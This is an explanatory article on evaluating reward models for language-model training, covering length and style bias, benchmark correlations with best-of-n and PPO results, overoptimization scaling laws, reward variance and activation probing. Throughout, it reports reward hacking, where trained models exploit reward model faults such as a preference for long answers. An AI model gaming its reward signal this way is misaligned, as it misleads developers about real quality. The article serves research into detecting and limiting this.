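The 72-billion-parameter reward model gave the best style-controlled score. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the result depended heavily on whether style control was on, and the language model's reward rose mainly because its answers got longer. Answer length stayed much steadier with the largest reward model. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, was about 3% higher with the largest reward model than with the smallest, while results on code differed by less than 1%.

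Wang and colleagues give exact ArenaHard figures for some related runs. The stabilisers in the table are changes to the training procedure that prevent collapse, such as squeezing extreme rewards into a fixed range.

| Reward model and stabilisers | Best step | ArenaHard | With style control | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, few | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 3.6 |
| 7B, more | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 2.1 |
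| 7B, all | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 5.0 |
| 72B, all | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 0.9 |
| 72B, none | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 1.7 |

The 72B rows come from a different and much stronger language model, so the drops aren't directly comparable between the two sizes. Between the second and third 7B rows, the ordinary score rises by 2.1 points and the style-controlled score falls by 0.8. The stabilisers let training run for longer, and the gains from the extra steps seem to come from style.

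Two reward models three benchmark points apart can therefore differ more in reliability during training than their scores suggest. A slight preference for long answers makes a reward model misjudge only a few pairs on a fixed test, but during training the optimiser can exploit that preference on every prompt.

### Choosing the best of 16

Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to test how well RewardBench 2 predicts results. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak language model, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following. For each prompt, they graded the response that each reward model scored highest as if it were the language model's only answer.

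The correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the average result was 0.87. Of the benchmark's six categories, Factuality predicted the results best. Focus and Ties predicted them less well. This matters for SARM because its lead over larger models depended on Focus. Malik and colleagues point out that none of the seven tests directly measures the skills in Focus and Ties.

The weak language model was a deliberate choice, because stronger ones got so many of their 16 answers right that it hardly mattered which answer a reward model picked. For a developer who already has a strong language model, a higher benchmark score will probably help less than the correlation suggests, at least on tests as easy as these. *RM-Bench* also reports that higher scores on its benchmark go with better best-of-n results in mathematics and code.

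### Seventeen training runs

Malik and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows six of the runs. The best-of-16 and final scores come from different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After training |
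|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu backbone, Tulu and Skywork data | 85.9 | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu backbone, Tulu data, one pass | 76.2 | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu backbone, Tulu data, three passes | 77.0 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu backbone, Skywork data | 88.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama Instruct backbone, both datasets | 88.9 | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu backbone, reversed labels | 21.9 | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

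Nine of the reward models had a Tulu backbone and were trained on the same kind of prompts as the language model. Their RewardBench 2 scores range from 49.8 to 68.7, but the language models trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Within this group, a higher RewardBench 2 score was not associated with a better language model.

In the published scores, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and the result of training is 0.72 across all 17 runs, but this comes mostly from the reward model in the last row of the table. Without it, the correlation is 0.21. The team deliberately spoiled three of the reward models by training them on reversed labels. Among the other 14, the correlation is −0.72, because the highest-scoring reward models had the wrong backbone for this language model.

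If a 19-point difference had no visible effect, losing one or two points by using readable parts shouldn't have much either. But in these runs a penalty kept the language model close to its starting version, and the team reported the best checkpoint of each run, so reward model faults that only show up late in training would have had little effect on the results. Nvidia's team trained without that penalty in its main recipe and looked specifically at style, which may be why it found differences between reward models that all scored above 90.

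### Why the highest scorers did worst

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17 and were the best at picking among 16 responses. But the language model trained with them, Tulu 3 8B SFT, scored only 54.5 to 56.4. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pretrained network, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. Sharing that network was apparently not enough to make the reward models effective for training.

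The choice of prompts also mattered. Two reward models had the right backbone but were trained only on Skywork's data, whose prompts differ from those used in the reinforcement learning. They led to final scores of 57.0 and 58.5. Nvidia similarly found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data made its runs unstable and sometimes caused them to collapse, so the team reused prompts from the preference pairs. It also removed mathematics prompts, which had lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%.

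Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model, rather than download the finished reward model. They also found that reward models tend to rank text written by models in their own backbone's family slightly higher than other reward models do. That might contribute to the mismatch, but they didn't test this.

The evidence on shared origin is fairly thin because it comes from only one language model and one backbone of a different origin. Nvidia's results show that the rule has exceptions. Its 72-billion-parameter reward model came from Qwen2.5 and its 8-billion-parameter language model from Qwen3, a later generation, yet training still raised the ArenaHard score from 70.0 to 91.0. The reward model's size or the matching prompts may have made up for the different origin.

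### The overoptimization curves of 2022

The idea that larger reward models hold up better under training goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton found human labels too expensive for the number of experiments they planned at OpenAI, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels, optimised a language model against each one, and tracked the gold model's scores for the language model's responses.

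The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the smaller reward model's score kept going up. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting behaviour. The gold score R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The first formula, proposed after results for n up to 1,000, then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000.

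β declined smoothly as reward models got larger. The table uses made-up figures to show how halving β would affect best-of-n if α stayed at 1.

| n | d | Gold score, β = 0.2 | Gold score, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 2.16 |

The worse reward model gets 84% of the better one's gain with 16 candidates, but only 54% with 60,000. Its gain peaks at about 1,400 candidates and then falls. The benefit of a better reward model therefore depends on how hard the developer optimises against it.

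In reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues found that α was nearly the same for all reward model sizes in this setting, so a modest fall in β moves the peak to a much larger d. Penalizing drift from the starting model did not raise the gold score achievable at a given distance. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, although the team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

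They found that reward models of every size hardly beat guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. They also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on unseen pairs are equally robust, whatever mix of size and data produced that error. If that holds generally, better data could make small reward models, such as the smaller Skywork-Reward-V2 ones, robust as well as accurate.

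The gold model's labels were correct by definition. This is a major limitation of the experiments, because the curves leave out the harm done when people's recorded choices differ from what they want.

### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits it there too. Smaller networks relied more on simple features such as length, in line with what Nvidia later saw in its reward models. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but did not prevent overoptimization.

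Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues later found one, which relates the peak gold score to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The rule explained 95% to 99% of the variation in that score from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and it held even when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

Their theory also implies that a developer should stop optimising at a KL divergence that grows in step with log M. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1 for large n, ten times as many comparisons should support roughly ten times as many candidates. Optimising less than this leaves some of the data's value unused, and optimising more leads the language model to exploit the reward model's errors.

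Another remedy is to collect fresh feedback and retrain the reward model during training. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score, so each further round adds less than the one before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows overoptimization, with diminishing gains.

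Making the trained model larger doesn't remove the problem either. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that they overoptimised by about the same amount. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports less reward hacking in larger models, but the rate was still 11.9% for a model with 32 billion parameters trained with the better of two reward designs.

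### When a perfectly accurate reward model trains slowly

Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are, but reinforcement learning depends on that distance. Reward variance measures how much the scores differ among the responses a language model is likely to write. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that training is slow when this variance is low, however accurate the reward model is.

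Suppose a language model gives four responses to a prompt with equal probability (all figures made up).

| Response | True quality | Accurate model's score | Less accurate model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.47 | 0.2 |

The first reward model ranks all six pairs correctly. The second reverses B and C, so its accuracy is 83%. Both models' scores average 0.5. A small training step makes a response more likely in proportion to how far its score is above that average. The resulting gain in true quality is proportional to the sum, over the four responses, of (quality − 0.5) × (score − 0.5).

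- Accurate model: 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.032
- Less accurate model: 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.32

The less accurate model produces ten times the improvement in the first step. Its variance is 0.075, against 0.0005 for the accurate one.

Multiplying the accurate model's scores by ten would close the gap in this example, so the Princeton team put all its reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Even then, variance can be low if a reward model's scores vary widely across responses in general but are similar for the responses this particular language model writes. Some algorithms, including the one Nvidia used, also rescale the scores separately for each prompt. In the example, that would put the accurate model slightly ahead. The Princeton team reports that its conclusions also apply to an algorithm of this kind.

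The team treated ArmoRM's reward as the true quality and trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. It also trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and built a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows three of the six, plus ArmoRM. "Own responses" come from the language model being trained, and "other responses" come from an existing dataset, as in a benchmark.

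| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy, own responses | Accuracy, other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the language model's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The compressed version improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the imperfect reward models worked better than ArmoRM, which was always right by definition. After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with the average of the two. The negative correlation is partly due to the compressed model, which the team built to be accurate and slow, so it doesn't show that accuracy does harm.

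Accuracy mattered more as training went on, because with the imperfect reward models true quality levelled off sooner and could fall. In another experiment with public reward models, the score from the model with the highest variance rose fastest during training, but that model was too inaccurate to produce the best language model. The best reward model also depended on the language model being trained.

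The first two rows of the table also show how a benchmark can mislead. The reward model trained on the existing dataset scores 13 points higher on that dataset's responses but 7 points lower on responses the language model writes. Reward models with this pattern worked poorly in training and tended to cause reward hacking.

None of this applies to best-of-n, where only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

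### What MRMBench measures

Pairwise accuracy also can't show which qualities a reward model has learned. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang et al., 2025) gives the example of two answers about mitochondria, a short, correct one that scores 1.23 and a wordy, wrong one that scores −0.92. The ranking is right, but it could reflect correctness, brevity or both.

The benchmark MRMBench examines a reward model's activations instead of its scores. For each of six qualities (harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), it freezes the reward model and trains a small linear classifier to predict people's labels from the activations at the last token. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about that quality. Testing whether the reward head uses that information requires an audit that changes the responses or the model.

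No reward model ranked high on all six qualities. Scores rose only loosely with size. On the harder version, which has three labels per quality, the best listed model with 2 billion parameters averages 62.4, compared with 66.1 at 7 billion, 67.0 at 8 billion and 63.6 at 13 billion.

On the easier version, which has two labels, five reward models get exactly 90.9% on complexity. Their classifiers may answer "basic" every time, since about 87% of the training examples have that label. One of the five, RM-Gemma-2B, gets 54.5% on harmlessness in the easy version and 45.5% in the hard one. These add up to 100, as they would if its classifier always answered "harmful" in one version and "harmless" in the other. Its average of 74.4 is only about five points below the best model's 79.6, so small differences on the easy version probably mean little.

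To test whether the harder version predicts training results, Huo and colleagues built ten reward models from two Llama backbones and used each to train the same language model. The correlation with the final win rate was 0.89 for MRMBench, 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench. With ten reward models, the difference between MRMBench and RM-Bench could easily be due to chance, but RewardBench again looks like a poor guide for choosing among similar reward models. The tests also take little compute. Training the harmlessness classifier for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 40 minutes on two processors.

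The same activations can help during training. Huo and colleagues grouped labelled examples by quality and found the centre of each group. They ignored the reward for any new response far from every centre, reasoning that the reward model was probably judging something unfamiliar. The language model's win rate was 62.5% with this method, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when the team discarded the same number of responses at random. These results come from a single random seed, but the lower win rate with random discarding suggests that the choice of responses mattered. The method works on black-box reward models, so it provides some of the practical benefit of inspection without readable scores.

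### Accuracy, cost and inspection in three uses

For training, a team should worry most about faults that an optimiser can exploit. It can usually afford a large reward model, because it pays for the scoring once per run. Benchmark scores are enough to rule out bad candidates. The team could then have people label a few hundred pairs of its own model's responses to its own training prompts. With 400 pairs, the standard error is about 2.4 points, roughly enough to detect the 7-point gap that the Princeton team found. The spread of the reward model's scores on those responses is also worth checking.

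A small loss of accuracy is acceptable in a reward model used for training if its readable parts help someone find a length bias before it affects the trained model. That is a judgment call, since both Malik's and Nvidia's training experiments used only black-box reward models. The advice to build the reward model from one's own language model is also easier to follow with some readable designs than with others. A sparse mixture needs only a new head, while SARM needs a new sparse autoencoder for each backbone, and SparseRM depends on someone having published one.

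Filtering puts the least optimization pressure on a reward model. Keeping the best of 10 to 30 responses changes the language model only slightly, so a small reward model's faults can do less damage. Benchmark accuracy predicts the results of filtering well, and the compute needed for each score matters because there may be millions of scores. A small reward model with an ordinary head is the natural choice, and one that writes out its reasons is hard to justify. Readable features are still useful when a team wants to remove data for a specific reason, as with the refusal labels on LMArena.

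For auditing, being able to inspect the reward model matters most, and speed hardly matters. A judge that takes 9.5 seconds per response can score 2,000 responses in a little over five hours. The team should audit the reward model it uses, because a readable substitute's explanations apply only to its own scores. Comparing the two models' scores can still help people find responses to read where the scores differ. Some checks are simpler than any of these methods. For example, Nvidia's team confirmed its smallest reward model's main fault from training curves that showed the answers getting longer.
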